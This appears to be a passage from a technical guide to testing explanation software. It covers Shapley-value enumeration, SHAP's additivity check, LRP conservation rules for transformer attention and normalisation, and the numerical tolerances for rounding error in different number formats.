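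A notebook on nbviewer shows the difference this can make, using two decision trees trained on 1,000 rows with two features, which have equal values in 800 of the rows. Both trees predict 0 for (0, 0), 100 for (1, 1) and 50 otherwise, but one splits on the first feature at the top and the other on the second. For the input (1, 1), the SHAP library's tree code returned (32.5, 17.5) for one tree and (17.5, 32.5) for the other. Enumeration with interventional absence gave (25, 25) for both trees, and all of these pairs sum to 50.

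The asymmetry follows from the path-dependent definition, although the notebook calls it a bug. In the first tree, fixing only the first feature leads to a branch where 400 of the 500 training rows have a second feature of 1, so the output is 0.8·100 + 0.2·50 = 90. Fixing only the second feature gives 0.5·100 + 0.5·50 = 75, because the top split divides the rows evenly. The first feature's score is the average of 90 − 50 and 100 − 75, which is 32.5.

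The value function can also depend on whether the user supplies an optional argument. According to SHAP's documentation, TreeExplainer now uses interventional absence if the user supplies background data and path-dependent absence otherwise. The expected sum can change with this choice. In shapiq, another Shapley library, the output with no features is the average prediction over the reference dataset in interventional mode, but comes from the training counts stored in the trees in path-dependent mode.

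### Enumeration as the reference

Shapley value code can be checked on a small model by enumerating every set of features, which gives the exact scores. Any faster program that uses the same value function must match each of those scores. Enumeration is too slow for most real models because d features have 2ᵈ sets, which is 1,024 for ten features and about a million for twenty. Background data multiplies the number of model runs by the number of rows.

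XGBoost's developers test their fast tree algorithm this way. XGBoost is a library for building large collections of decision trees, and its test file, available as Debian's *test_shap.py*, begins with an AND function, which returns 1 for (1, 1) and 0 for the other three inputs. For (1, 1), each feature must score 0.375, which brings the total to 1 when added to the average output of 0.25. The file then compares the fast algorithm with enumeration on this function, on random data with two features, and on ten trees with five features, where enumeration covers 32 sets of features. The combined difference must be below 0.0001 each time. The enumeration code reads the splits and row counts from a text version of the model and follows the branches itself, so it is largely independent of the algorithm under test.

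The same file contains a function that checks whether the scores sum to the prediction, but the lines that would run it are commented out. A separate test checks the sums with a tolerance of 0.001. Anyone who relies on such a test suite can check it by putting a deliberate error in the code and seeing whether a test fails.

Testing on the AND function can also catch a wrong setting. SHAP's tree code has a faster "approximate" option that considers the features only in the order the tree splits on them. On a tree that splits on x1 first, the average output goes from 0.25 to 0.5 and then to 1, so this option gives (0.25, 0.5) instead of (0.375, 0.375). A conservation test would miss the difference because both pairs sum to 0.75.

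Enumeration can work even on a large model if the program uses a single baseline. The user chooses an input that differs from the baseline in only ten features. The other features have the same value whether they are present or absent, so they must score zero. Running the model on all 1,024 combinations of the ten features gives their exact scores.

### Models with known scores

On a linear model with interventional absence, adding feature i changes the average output by its weight times its value minus its background mean, or wᵢ·(xᵢ − mean). This change is the same whichever other features are present, so it is the feature's Shapley value. In the example above, the background means are 0.5 and 1, so the scores are 2·(1 − 0.5) = 1 and −3·(2 − 1) = −3. The conditional scores of (−1, −1) differ from these because the two features are correlated.

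The same argument covers any additive model, which is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. If gi is the function for feature i, that feature's Shapley value is gi(xi) minus the average of gi over the background data. The kernelshap package for R includes a test of this (R Project, 2025). The test fits models, some with logarithms and polynomials of a feature, to iris flower measurements. It then checks that the additive formula matches the package's general Shapley code when the background is the full training data.

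The nonlinear terms make this a stronger test. On a linear model, averaging the outputs over all background rows gives the same result as running the model once on the average row, so a program passes the test whichever it does. For f(x) = x² with an input of 4 and background values of 1 and 3, the average output is 5 and the score should be 16 − 5 = 11. A program that uses the average row subtracts 2² = 4 and returns 12.

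A feature that the model ignores must score zero with a single baseline or interventional absence. The same is true with path-dependent absence if the tree never splits on the feature. SHAP's tutorial on simple trees shows this with two unused features. With conditional absence, an ignored feature can get a non-zero score. If the model is f(x) = 2·x1 and the background rows are again (0, 0) and (1, 2), the interventional scores for (1, 2) are (1, 0), but the conditional scores are (0.5, 0.5). Knowing x2 reveals x1, so x2 gets half the credit. A non-zero score for an unused feature may therefore mean that the program uses conditional absence.

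Two features that the model treats interchangeably must get equal scores if their values are equal and their backgrounds match. For x1·x2 at (1, 1), the scores are (0.5, 0.5) with the baseline (0, 0), but (0.75, 0.25) with the baseline (0, 0.5), because the backgrounds differ. The path-dependent way of handling absent features can break this rule even when the backgrounds match, as it did for the two trees in the notebook.

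### Why samplers almost always pass the sum test

Programs for larger models estimate Shapley values from a sample of sets or orders. KernelSHAP, a widely used example, fits a linear formula to the value function:

v(S) ≈ v(none) + the scores of the features in S

A weighted regression fits the scores. With d features, a set S has the weight (d − 1) / (C · |S| · (d − |S|)), where C is the number of sets of size |S|. The denominator is zero for the empty set and the full set, so their weights are infinite and the fitted formula must match their outputs exactly. This forces the scores to sum to v(all) − v(none). A program can impose this sum as a constraint and fit the scores to the outputs for the other sets.

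In the small network, the scores are constrained to sum to 5. The output changes by −1 with x1 alone and by 5 with x2 alone, for a total of 4. The two sets have equal weight, so the regression adds half of the missing 1 to each score. This gives (−0.5, 5.5), the exact Shapley values.

Now suppose the program samples only the set containing x1. The regression gives x1 a score of −1, and the constraint gives x2 the remaining 6. If a programmer instead confuses present and absent features, which swaps the outputs for x1 and x2, the result is (5.5, −0.5). The scores still sum to 5 in both cases.

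Permutation sampling adds the features in random orders and averages the resulting changes in output. Within each order, the intermediate outputs cancel when the changes are summed, so the scores have the exact sum after just one order. On the small network, each order gives scores of either (−1, 6) or (0, 5). After 100 random orders, each score is typically still off by about 0.05, even though the sum is exact.

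If the user computes the expected sum separately, a sum test on either method can still show that the program explained the wrong class or used the wrong background. The test doesn't measure sampling error, but the user can do so by comparing the scores with exact values from enumeration on a small model, then increasing the number of samples. Four times as many random orders should roughly halve the typical error. If the error levels off above zero, the program probably has a fault.

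Some programs run each feature order forward and then backward, which cancels part of the sampling error. If a model's features interact only in pairs, one forward and backward run gives the exact answer, because each feature in a pair is added second once. The test model therefore needs an interaction among at least three features. For x1·x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, running the order x1, x2, x3 forward and backward gives (0.5, 0, 0.5), while the exact scores are 1/3 each.

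In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested Captum's KernelSHAP and its permutation sampler on small hand-built networks. Both had an error of 0.000 on a linear model. On an AND function, the mean squared error was 0.355 for KernelSHAP and 0.010 for the sampler. The reference scores came from setting inputs to a baseline value and weren't exact Shapley values, so part of either error could come from that difference. But both programs estimate the same quantity, so the gap between their errors means at least one was inaccurate.

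KernelSHAP's regression gives exact Shapley values for any model when it includes every set of features. Lee and colleagues suggest that methods built on a linear formula, such as KernelSHAP, do worse on strongly nonlinear models, but sampling too few sets seems a more likely cause than the linear formula.

### The SHAP library's additivity check

SHAP's tree and deep-learning tools check the sum by default, through the check_additivity option. The check is more informative for trees than for samplers because SHAP's tree code typically works from its own copy of the trees, and comparing the sum with the original model's prediction can reveal errors in that copy.

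SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) record several such errors, as well as false alarms. Version 0.47.1, from March 2025, corrected wrong scores for missing data with newer versions of the machine learning library scikit-learn. It also fixed tolerances that were too tight and an integer overflow, both in the check itself. Version 0.52.0, from May 2026, fixed offsets in the sums for XGBoost models with several classes when the tree code ran on a graphics processor, which occurred because the program did not keep a separate starting value for each class.

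The documentation for Alibi, another explanation library, reports that interventional scores for an XGBoost model did not add up for some examples. It also describes a 0.5 offset, which it attributes to the SHAP library. A gap that is the same for every input usually means a constant is missing or counted twice, while a varying gap suggests an error in the scores.

Libraries also differ in whether the returned numbers include the output with no features. SHAP stores it separately as expected_value, so the user has to add it before comparing the total with the prediction. XGBoost returns it as an extra column, and shapiq's example includes it among the values it sums, so adding it again would make correct code fail the check.

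### Log-odds and probabilities

Many apparent failures come from comparing the sum with the wrong output. By default, SHAP's tree code explains the log-odds (logit) for an XGBoost classifier but probabilities for a scikit-learn random forest classifier.

Suppose the expected log-odds are −1 and two features score 1.5 and 0.5. The total is 1, but the model's predicted probability is 0.731. The scores are correct, because the sigmoid of 1 is 0.731. The user has to apply the sigmoid to the total. Applying it to each score separately gives 0.818 and 0.622, which have no useful meaning here.

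Explaining the probability directly gives different scores. If the log-odds are an additive function of these two features and the program uses a single baseline, the probability is 0.269 with neither feature, 0.622 with only the first, 0.378 with only the second and 0.731 with both. The Shapley values are about 0.354 and 0.109, which sum to the 0.462 change in probability, apart from rounding. SHAP's check currently runs only for the model's raw output (the margin), so anyone explaining probabilities has to check the sum themselves.

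Some models adjust their predictions further, and users must allow for this when they compare a prediction with the sum. DataRobot's *SHAP reference* lists offsets, exposure terms and limits on the prediction, such as a minimum of zero. The scores and predictions must also come from the same rows in the same order, according to SHAP's documentation.

### The check for deep models

SHAP's DeepExplainer extends DeepLIFT by averaging over background samples. Its documentation describes the scores as approximate Shapley values that sum to the model's output minus the average background output. With the single baseline (0, 0), the DeepLIFT rule gives (−1, 6) on the small network, while the exact Shapley values are (−0.5, 5.5). Exact values from enumeration are therefore not a valid reference for DeepExplainer's scores in general, although the two must agree on a linear model.

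An older copy of the TensorFlow version, *deep_tf.py* on GitHub, stops with an error if the largest gap reaches 0.01. According to the error message, the cause is rounding or an unsupported operation, and users should judge the gap against the scale of the model's outputs. The scale matters because the limit is absolute. If a model's outputs range from 0 to 0.005, scores of zero for every feature would pass, and if the outputs are in the millions, rounding alone could cause a failure.

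In this version, the check can also compare scores with the wrong class's output. The ranked_outputs option returns scores only for the classes with the highest outputs, but the check still goes through the classes in their original order. It may compare the scores for class 7 with the output for class 0, so correct scores can fail.

Users can switch the check off, which removes the error message but leaves any fault in place. According to a GitHub issue, developers did this in their tests of skorch models (PyTorch networks with a scikit-learn interface) after the check failed, and the scores might then be inaccurate. A user who has to switch the check off to get any scores can compute the gap by hand for a few inputs to see whether it is small enough to be rounding error.

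## How do the checks work on transformers?

Transformers need their own versions of these tests. Gradient×Input scores sum to the output on a ReLU network without biases, but they generally don't on a transformer, because it normalises its values, multiplies computed values together and applies softmax between layers. LRP has special rules for these operations, and code can implement any of these rules incorrectly.

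A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Each number is a feature, and a token's score is the sum of its features' scores. The network then updates the lists in a series of blocks. Attention blocks bring in information from other tokens, while multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks process each token separately. Each block adds its result to the existing list through a skip connection. LRP treats this addition like any other weighted sum.

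### Why normalisation cancels the scores

Normalisation keeps the numbers in a list at a standard size. RMSNorm, the version used in Llama models, divides them by their root mean square r. For the list (1, 7), the squares average (1 + 49)/2 = 25, so r = 5 and the normalised list y is (0.2, 1.4). Suppose the output is f = 3·y1 + y2, which equals 2 here.

Doubling the input to (2, 14) also doubles r, so the output stays at 2. By Euler's theorem, if scaling a function's input doesn't change its output, its Gradient×Input scores must sum to zero. At the original input, (1, 7), the gradient is (0.56, −0.08), which gives scores of (0.56, −0.56).

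In practice the sum isn't exactly zero, because the layer adds a small constant ε under the square root to avoid dividing by zero. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) shows that for LayerNorm, the version in GPT-2 and BERT, which subtracts the mean before dividing, the fraction of the relevance that remains is ε/(ε + variance). With a variance of 1 and PyTorch's default ε of 0.00001, this is about one part in 100,000.

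GPT-2 and Llama normalise the list just before they compute the logits, so Gradient×Input scores taken at that point sum to almost zero, whatever the logit. Scores taken at the embeddings can sum to something else because of the skip connections. Suppose the embedding is (0, 7), and a block that begins with its own normalisation adds (1, 0) to make (1, 7). The direct path gives the embedding 0·0.56 + 7·(−0.08) = −0.56, and the scores from the path through the block sum to zero, so the total is −0.56. It is negative, even though the logit is 2, because the block raised the logit from 1.41.

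This may partly explain a result that surprised Ali and colleagues. They compared the sum of the scores with the output for two transformers, one classifying movie reviews and the other handwritten digits. For the digits, the Gradient×Input sums tended to fall as the output rose.

### Why attention and gates count relevance twice

In an attention layer, each token has a query, a key and a value, all computed by weighted sums. To update one token, the layer multiplies that token's query by every token's key to get attention scores. Softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, so the resulting attention weights sum to 1. The layer's output is the average of the values, using these weights.

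In this example, the layer updates the second of two tokens, x1 = 2 and x2 = 1, each a single number. The second token's query is x2 times ln 3 (about 1.099), the keys equal the tokens, and each value is four times its token.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention score | 2.197 | 1.099 |
| Exponential of the score | 9 | 3 |
| Attention weight | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Value | 8 | 4 |
| Weight × value | 6 | 1 |

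The output is 7, but the Gradient×Input scores (7.65, 1) sum to 8.65. A small rise in x1 increases both its value and its attention weight, and Gradient×Input counts both effects in full. Ali and colleagues show that the excess is twice the covariance of the attention scores and the values, a measure of how much they rise together. In this example the covariance is 0.82, which accounts for the excess of 1.65 after rounding.

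Llama's MLP blocks also multiply two computed values, a gate and a signal. If the gate is 0.5 and the signal is 6, the product is 3. Gradient×Input gives 3 to each factor, so the total relevance doubles. An LRP program makes the same mistake if it applies the ordinary rule to each factor in turn while treating the other as a fixed weight. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) proves this for matrix products. If relevance doubles exactly at one layer, a missing product rule is a likely cause.

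### Treating the awkward parts as constants

Ali and colleagues restore conservation by holding the attention weights and each normalisation's divisor constant during the backward pass. Normalisation then becomes a fixed rescaling, and attention becomes a weighted sum with fixed weights. LRP already has a conserving rule for both.

In the attention example, the tokens get scores of 6 and 1, which sum to the output of 7. In the RMSNorm example, the scores are 0.6 and 1.4, which sum to 2.

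Programmers can get these scores by detaching the constants and running Gradient×Input on the modified model. Arras and colleagues prove this for each type of layer. In a product z = g·s, g is the attention weight or gate and s is the value or signal. If D is the derivative of the model's output with respect to z, then z has relevance z·D. When the program detaches g, the derivative with respect to s is g·D. Multiplying by s gives g·s·D = z·D, so s receives all the relevance and g receives none.

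For normalisation, the program detaches the divisor r in yi = xi/r. If Di is the derivative with respect to yi, the derivative with respect to xi is Di/r. Multiplying by xi gives yi·Di, which is the relevance of yi. LayerNorm's subtraction of the mean needs no change because it is a weighted sum without a bias, for which Gradient×Input equals LRP-0.

Many transformers use the activation functions GELU or SiLU, smooth variants of ReLU whose slope g′(z) differs from the ratio g(z)/z that LRP uses. At z = 1, GELU has an output of 0.841 and a slope of 1.083, so the ordinary gradient passes back 29% too much relevance. The detached ratio described earlier corrects this.

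Ali and colleagues found that the sums of their attributions followed the model's outputs much more closely than those of Gradient×Input. They suggest that biases in the linear layers caused the small remaining gaps. Activation functions may also have contributed, because the method used the ordinary gradient outside attention and normalisation. Arras and colleagues note that early LRP code for transformers left out the activation rule in the MLP blocks.

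### AttnLRP and the relevance that softmax absorbs

Constant attention weights mean that queries and keys get no relevance, so the scores don't show why the model attended to one token and not another. Achtibat and colleagues therefore developed AttnLRP, which also sends relevance through the attention weights. It gives half of a product's relevance to each factor. For softmax, it uses this rule:

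relevance of score i = si · (Ri − pi · R)

Here si is the attention score, pi is the attention weight, Ri is that weight's relevance, and R is the total relevance of all the weights.

In the attention example, AttnLRP works as follows:

1. The products 6 and 1 each give half their relevance to the value and half to the attention weight. The values get 3 and 0.5, and so do the weights.
2. The weights' total relevance is 3.5. The first attention score gets 2.197 · (3 − 0.75·3.5) = 0.82, and the second gets 1.099 · (0.5 − 0.25·3.5) = −0.41.
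3. Each attention score is a product of a query and a key, so it gives half to each. The first token gets 0.41 through its key. The second token gets −0.21 through its key and 0.21 through its query, which cancel.

The final scores are (3.41, 0.5), which sum to 3.91 instead of 7. Softmax received 3.5 and passed on 0.41, so it absorbed the missing 3.09.

Achtibat and colleagues defend this loss by comparing softmax to a layer with a bias. If all N attention scores are zero, softmax still returns weights of 1/N, so part of its output doesn't come from its input. Setting the model's biases to zero doesn't remove this built-in constant.

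Forcing softmax to conserve relevance can produce extremely large relevance values. Suppose a query and key each have two numbers, and their products are 1 and −1. The attention score is 0, but its softmax weight is positive and can have relevance. If a rule passes a relevance of 0.5 to that score, LRP-ε then divides by 0 + ε. With ε = 0.000001, the two products receive relevances of 500,000 and −500,000. In a test on a Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters, Achtibat and colleagues found that two rules that force softmax to conserve relevance produced values with magnitudes as large as 10¹⁵. With AttnLRP or constant attention weights, the values stayed between −4 and 4.

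AttnLRP is simple to add to code that already uses detaching. For a product a·b, Arras and colleagues compute half of it normally and detach the other half, which keeps the value at a·b but halves the gradient for each factor. Arras and colleagues also prove that the softmax rule is the same as Gradient×Input, so softmax needs no modification.

The table lists the changes for both methods, with detached quantities in square brackets.

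| Operation | LRP with constant attention | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Activation g(z) | z · [g(z)/z] | z · [g(z)/z] |
| Normalisation | Divide by [r] | Divide by [r] |
| Attention weight p times value v | [p] · v | ½·p·v + [½·p·v] |
| Gate g times signal s | [g] · s | ½·g·s + [½·g·s] |
| Query q times key k | No change, as no relevance arrives | ½·q·k + [½·q·k] |
| Softmax | No change, as no relevance arrives | No change |

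A method can lose relevance and still give useful explanations. In the grammar test by Arras and colleagues, AttnLRP had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.814 on the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, and LRP with constant attention had 0.533. On the small GPT-2, LRP did better, with 0.706 to AttnLRP's 0.634.

### Start with the forward pass

The modified model must return the same logit as the original, because detaching affects only the gradient. Running both models on the same input is quick and catches mistakes such as computing ½·a·b and forgetting to add the detached half. *HiLRP* reports that the outputs differed by less than 0.000001 for two image models, CrossViT and the image half of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions.

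This test doesn't show whether the program detached anything. A model with no detached quantities at all also returns the right logit.

PyTorch's built-in attention function makes it harder to detach the attention weights because it doesn't return them. For LRP with constant attention, the user can instead detach the queries and keys before calling the function. This has the same effect because the weights depend only on the queries and keys.

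### Add up the scores with the attention weights held constant

The next test uses the constant-attention rules, even if the user plans to run AttnLRP later. When all biases are zero and every other source of relevance is counted, the scores must sum to the logit.

The constants to remove include the biases in the linear layers and the shift that LayerNorm adds after rescaling, both of which PyTorch names "bias". Biases that affect only the queries and keys don't matter here, because no relevance reaches them. Standard Llama models have no biases in their linear layers, and their RMSNorm layers have no shift, so this test requires no changes to their weights.

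On a transformer, doubling the input doesn't reveal a leftover constant, because normalisation stops the output from doubling even when all the biases are zero. Instead, the user can keep the biases and add up their shares with automatic differentiation, as on a ReLU network, but using the modified model. The token scores and bias shares must sum to the original logit. If they don't, the program omits a constant or breaks a rule.

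Some classifiers built on BERT apply tanh to the first token's vector before the final layer. A program that handles GELU but not this tanh fails the conservation test. At z = 2, tanh outputs 0.964 but has a slope of only 0.071, so the ordinary gradient passes back about 15% of the relevance.

It also helps to check the queries and keys, which must get exactly zero relevance in this test. A non-zero value means the program left some attention weights attached.

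For AttnLRP, the program can record how much relevance enters and leaves each softmax. With the biases at zero, the token scores plus the relevance lost at the softmaxes must equal the logit. In the attention example, this gives 3.91 + 3.09 = 7. Any remaining gap points to a fault elsewhere.

The AttnLRP scores are also known in a simple case, when the user sets a layer's query weights and biases to zero. Every attention score is then zero, so the attention weights are all equal and softmax absorbs all the relevance it receives. In the example, both attention weights become 0.5 and the output becomes 6. Constant attention gives the tokens (4, 2), and AttnLRP must give exactly half, (2, 1). In a full transformer the factor isn't always one half, because some relevance bypasses the attention layer through the skip connection and some passes through several attention layers.

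### Undo the modifications

If the user removes every detach, including the detached halves in AttnLRP, the program must return plain Gradient×Input scores. Comparing these with a separate Gradient×Input calculation can reveal mistakes in the surrounding code, such as multiplying the gradient by the embeddings after normalisation instead of before.

A program whose modifications never ran also passes this check, so the user needs to check that the scores change when the detaches are restored. It helps to restore one type at a time. When only the normalisation divisors are still attached, the relevance just before each normalisation must sum to almost zero. If detaching a divisor doesn't change that sum, the detach isn't reaching the layer.

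This happened with timm, a popular library of image models. *HiLRP* explains that some of timm's normalisation layers are subclasses with their own forward code, so changing the parent class doesn't affect them. The HiLRP code therefore changes each class separately and stops if any normalisation layer runs its original code.

### Compare two ways of writing the same rules

An LRP program can apply the rules layer by layer or use detaching, and the two methods must give the same results when the stabiliser ε is negligible. Users can run both versions in LXT, the library from AttnLRP's developers, which offers a slower version with explicit rules alongside its faster default. Arras and colleagues found that their detach-based code was 1.83 to 1.98 times as fast as LXT's on the base version of BERT, and 1.54 to 1.61 times as fast on the one-billion-parameter Llama.

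Comparing individual scores can catch errors that leave the sum unchanged. For example, a programmer might misread the phrase "identity rule" and apply the rule to the whole LayerNorm layer. Achtibat and colleagues use it only for the division, and they handle the subtraction of the mean with the rule for linear layers.

For the list (1, 7), LayerNorm subtracts the mean of 4 and divides by the standard deviation of 3, which gives (−1, 1). If the output is y1 + 3·y2 = 2, where y1 and y2 are the normalised values, their relevance scores are −1 and 3. Copying these scores to the inputs gives (−1, 3), but the correct scores are (−0.33, 2.33) because each input also affects the mean. Both pairs sum to the output of 2, so a conservation test would not detect the error.

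Softmax code can have a similar fault. Libraries usually subtract the largest attention score from every score before taking exponentials, which avoids very large numbers and leaves the attention weights unchanged. In the example, the scores become 0 and −1.099. If explicit AttnLRP code multiplies by these shifted scores, the first gets no relevance and the second gets 0.41. The final token scores are (3, 0.91) instead of (3.41, 0.5). The softmax loss and the total are the same as before, so even accounting for all the relevance doesn't reveal the error. The detach-based version gives the right scores because it never multiplies by the attention scores.

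Explicit code also has to handle masked tokens. A left-to-right language model masks later tokens by setting their attention scores to minus infinity, which makes their attention weights zero. The softmax rule then multiplies minus infinity by zero, which gives "not a number". The code has to replace these results with zero.

Two programs can also disagree because they follow different conventions. In a gated MLP block, for example, one program may treat the gate as constant while the other treats the signal as constant. Both conserve relevance, but they send it back through different weights. When Achtibat and colleagues extend the constant-attention rules to these blocks, they detach (treat as constant) the factor that has gone through the activation function, so any comparison with their results should do the same.

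### Counting position embeddings

Attention by itself doesn't account for word order. BERT, GPT-2 and many image transformers therefore add a position embedding, a list of numbers for each place in the sequence, to the token's own embedding. The position embedding contributes to the output and receives a share of the relevance, even though it isn't a word or a pixel.

Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) show in *Revisiting LRP* that leaving out the position embedding's share of the relevance breaks conservation. They split the relevance between the token and position embeddings in proportion to their values. If the token's value is 3, the position's value is 1, and their sum of 4 has a relevance of 8, the token gets 6 and the position gets 2. A program that reports only the token's share is 2 short of the total, although each of its calculations is correct.

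The missing amount can be large. Bakish and colleagues measured it in three sizes of DeiT, an image transformer. Position embeddings had 16.75% of the total relevance in the tiny model, 22.39% in the small one and 9.22% in the base one.

For the sum test, the user can add the token and position scores together or, as Ali and colleagues did, measure the relevance just after the model adds the two embeddings. The sum must also include the scores for any other embeddings the model adds, such as the one BERT uses to mark which of two text segments a token belongs to, and for the learned "class" token in many image transformers.

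Llama uses rotary position embeddings, which rotate the queries and keys inside each attention layer. When the attention weights are treated as constants, no relevance reaches the rotations, so the sum test needs no position term. Bakish and colleagues' rule for AttnLRP gives the rotations a share of the relevance that arrives at the rotated queries and keys. A user who adopts this rule has to include that share in the total.

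The proof that this rule conserves relevance assumes that the rest of the method does too. AttnLRP's softmax rule doesn't, so the scores won't sum to the logit. The final map also keeps only positive contributions, so a user has to add up the scores before that step. Otherwise, the total will be too high whenever some contributions are negative.

### Relevance that vanished in hierarchical vision transformers

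*HiLRP* (September 2026) shows that the sum can fail badly without any visible sign in the heatmap. Its experiments used hierarchical vision transformers, which start with many small image patches and merge them in deeper layers. Some of these models limit attention to small windows, and others replace softmax with a calculation that takes less compute. AttnLRP has no published rules for several of these operations.

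*HiLRP* compared its own method with a naive extension of AttnLRP that uses AttnLRP's rules where they exist and ordinary gradients everywhere else. The *HiLRP* method sorts the operations into four types and has a rule for each. It treats attention weights as constants and applies LRP-γ to linear and convolutional layers.

The researchers ran both methods on 100 images per model, using publicly released models without retraining. They divided the sum of the input scores by the logit, so exact conservation would give 1. They also measured localisation with the Pointing Game, which counts how often the highest-scoring pixel falls on the labelled object.

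| Model | Naive AttnLRP: localisation | Naive AttnLRP: sum ÷ logit | HiLRP: localisation | HiLRP: sum ÷ logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 0.98 | 3.08 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| PVT-v2-b2 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.16 |

With the naive version, relevance disappeared in four models and more than tripled in the fifth. Yet the highest-scoring pixel fell on the object in 80% to 98% of the images. On Swin-B, the naive version scored slightly better than HiLRP.

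The RMSNorm example shows how this can happen. Its Gradient×Input scores of (0.56, −0.56) sum to zero, but one is still clearly higher. The photographs also made localisation easy, because most objects were large and near the centre. On average precision, another localisation measure, using the same central blob for every image beat most of the real methods.

HiLRP's own sums are far from 1, although the paper describes its method as preserving conservation. The paper attributes the gap to using LRP-γ where the network first processes the pixels. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because LRP-γ by itself conserves relevance and the released models still have their biases. Repeating the measurement on copies without biases would show how much of the gap the biases cause.

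Tests on separate operations gave much better results. With 64-bit numbers, seven types of attention conserved relevance to within 10⁻¹¹, and the error for merging patches was about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. These results support the individual rules, but they don't show that the program applies those rules everywhere in a full model.

The paper also compared the two ways of handling attention and found that the softmax rule from AttnLRP kept 0.29 of the relevance, while treating attention weights as constant kept 0.82. A low sum can therefore be normal with the softmax rule but a sign of a fault in code that uses constant weights.

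Some models remained difficult even with the new rules. On EfficientViT-B2, relevance grew sharply as γ approached zero, so the sum depended on a setting that shouldn't affect it. *HiLRP* left MobileViT-v2 out of the conservation results because that model normalises over the whole image at once. Treating the image-wide mean as a constant made localisation worse and didn't improve conservation.

The same problem can arise at a model's output. CLIP measures how well an image matches a caption by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. Rescaling the image's vector doesn't change the similarity, so the Gradient×Input scores at that vector sum to zero. *HiLRP* fixes this by detaching the lengths that the formula divides by, as it does with the divisor in normalisation.

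### Comparing scores with interventions

Researchers can also compare the relevance scores of a language model's internal parts with the effects of changing those parts. In activation patching, they run the model on two inputs, copy one part's values from one run into the other, and measure how much the output changes. Doing this for every part is slow, so attribution patching estimates the change in output by multiplying the difference in values by the gradient.

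*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and Khakzar, 2025) replaces the gradient in attribution patching with coefficients from LRP. It tests both versions on a task in which the model has to work out which person in a sentence receives something. For the outputs of the MLP blocks in GPT-2 Large, the LRP version's estimates had a correlation of 0.956 with the results of activation patching, compared with 0.006 for the gradient version.

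A correlation of 0.006 can occur even when the gradient code is correct, because the gradient describes very small changes and patching can make large ones. To test the code itself, the user needs a model whose output depends linearly on the part being changed. If f = 2·x1 − 3·x2 and patching raises x1 from 1 to 3, the output must rise by 2·2 = 4, and both estimates must be exactly 4.

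## How close must the numbers be, and how is a failed check traced?

Even a correct program rarely produces a conservation gap of exactly zero, because computers round most numbers. The user needs to know how large a gap rounding can cause before searching the code for a fault.

### Rounding in three number formats

Neural network software mostly uses three number formats. Double precision keeps about 16 significant digits and single precision about 7. Bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, keeps only 2 or 3. Between 4 and 8, the numbers in each format are this far apart:

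| Format | Distance from one number to the next |
|---|---|
| Double precision | 0.9 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Single precision | 0.0000005 |
| bfloat16 | 0.03 |

A logit of 5.01 becomes 5 in bfloat16, because the next available number is about 5.03. Rounding can cause much larger errors in sums. If a program adds up 1,000 scores of 1 and keeps the running total in bfloat16, the total stops at 256, because the next number in the format is 258 and 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Converting the scores to double precision before adding them prevents this, but it can't undo rounding from earlier in the backward pass.

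Bfloat16 may still be good enough for finding the most important features. Arras and colleagues used double precision for five of their six language models and bfloat16 for the largest, and found that numerical precision had almost no effect on their accuracy measures. A conservation test needs more precision because it depends on small differences between large numbers.

Single precision can also cause surprisingly large errors. When Koenen and Wright (2023) compared packages, some DeepLIFT scores differed by up to 0.001, which is 1,000 times their limit of 0.000001. All the differences above the limit came from networks with tanh activations. Tanh is nearly flat for large inputs, so DeepLIFT often divides one tiny difference by another. If a tanh neuron's input goes from 2 to 2.0001, its output rises by only about 0.000007, and single-precision rounding can change that rise by almost 1%.

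The simplest way to recognise rounding error is to repeat the test in double precision, where representable numbers are about 500 million times closer together. This almost eliminates a gap caused by rounding but leaves one caused by a coding error. In PyTorch, calling `.double()` on the model converts its weights, but the user also has to convert the input and any baseline or background data.

The LRP stabiliser ε causes a gap in any format. On the small network without biases, an ε of 0.000001 leaves a gap of about 0.000002, so a limit below that would reject correct code.

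In double precision, the weights of a model with three billion parameters need about 24 gigabytes of memory, compared with 6 in bfloat16. If the model doesn't fit, the user can test a smaller one with the same types of layers and random weights.

### Choosing a scale for the gap

The common practice of dividing the gap by the expected sum gives a misleading relative error when large positive and negative scores nearly cancel. Suppose two features should score 1,000 and −999.99, so the expected sum is 0.01. Single-precision numbers near 1,000 are about 0.00006 apart, so rounding can easily cause a gap of 0.0001. That is 1% of the expected sum, which looks like a fault, but only 0.000005% of the sum of the absolute scores (1,999.99).

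The sum of absolute scores is therefore a better scale, with one adjustment:

scaled gap = |expected sum − actual sum| / (the larger of |expected sum| and the sum of absolute scores)

Without the adjustment, a program that returned only zeros would cause a division by zero. With it, the scaled gap is 1.

Dividing the gap by the sum of absolute scores makes the check too lenient if the program produces huge scores by mistake. If a near-zero denominator adds 500,000 to one score and −500,000 to another, a gap of 0.5 becomes a scaled gap of only 0.0000005. Printing the sum as well helps catch this, and a sum thousands of times the output is a reason to investigate. Koenen and Wright warn that cancelling contributions in very deep networks can make LRP scores grow until they approach the limits of the number format. The growth may happen in the middle of the network, so it helps to check the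 hidden layers as well as the features.

Reasonable starting limits for the scaled gap are 10⁻¹⁰ in double precision and 10⁻⁵ in single precision, if ε is zero or negligible. These are rules of thumb, since rounding errors build up with the number of calculations. Integrated Gradients needs a looser limit because it uses a finite number of steps.

For a reduction test, the user can divide the largest difference between the two sets of scores by the largest absolute score in the reference. An average difference can hide an error in a single feature. For example, Koenen and Wright averaged over all 3,072 input values of their images, so an error of 0.003 in one value would have produced an average below their limit.

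### Making the test repeatable

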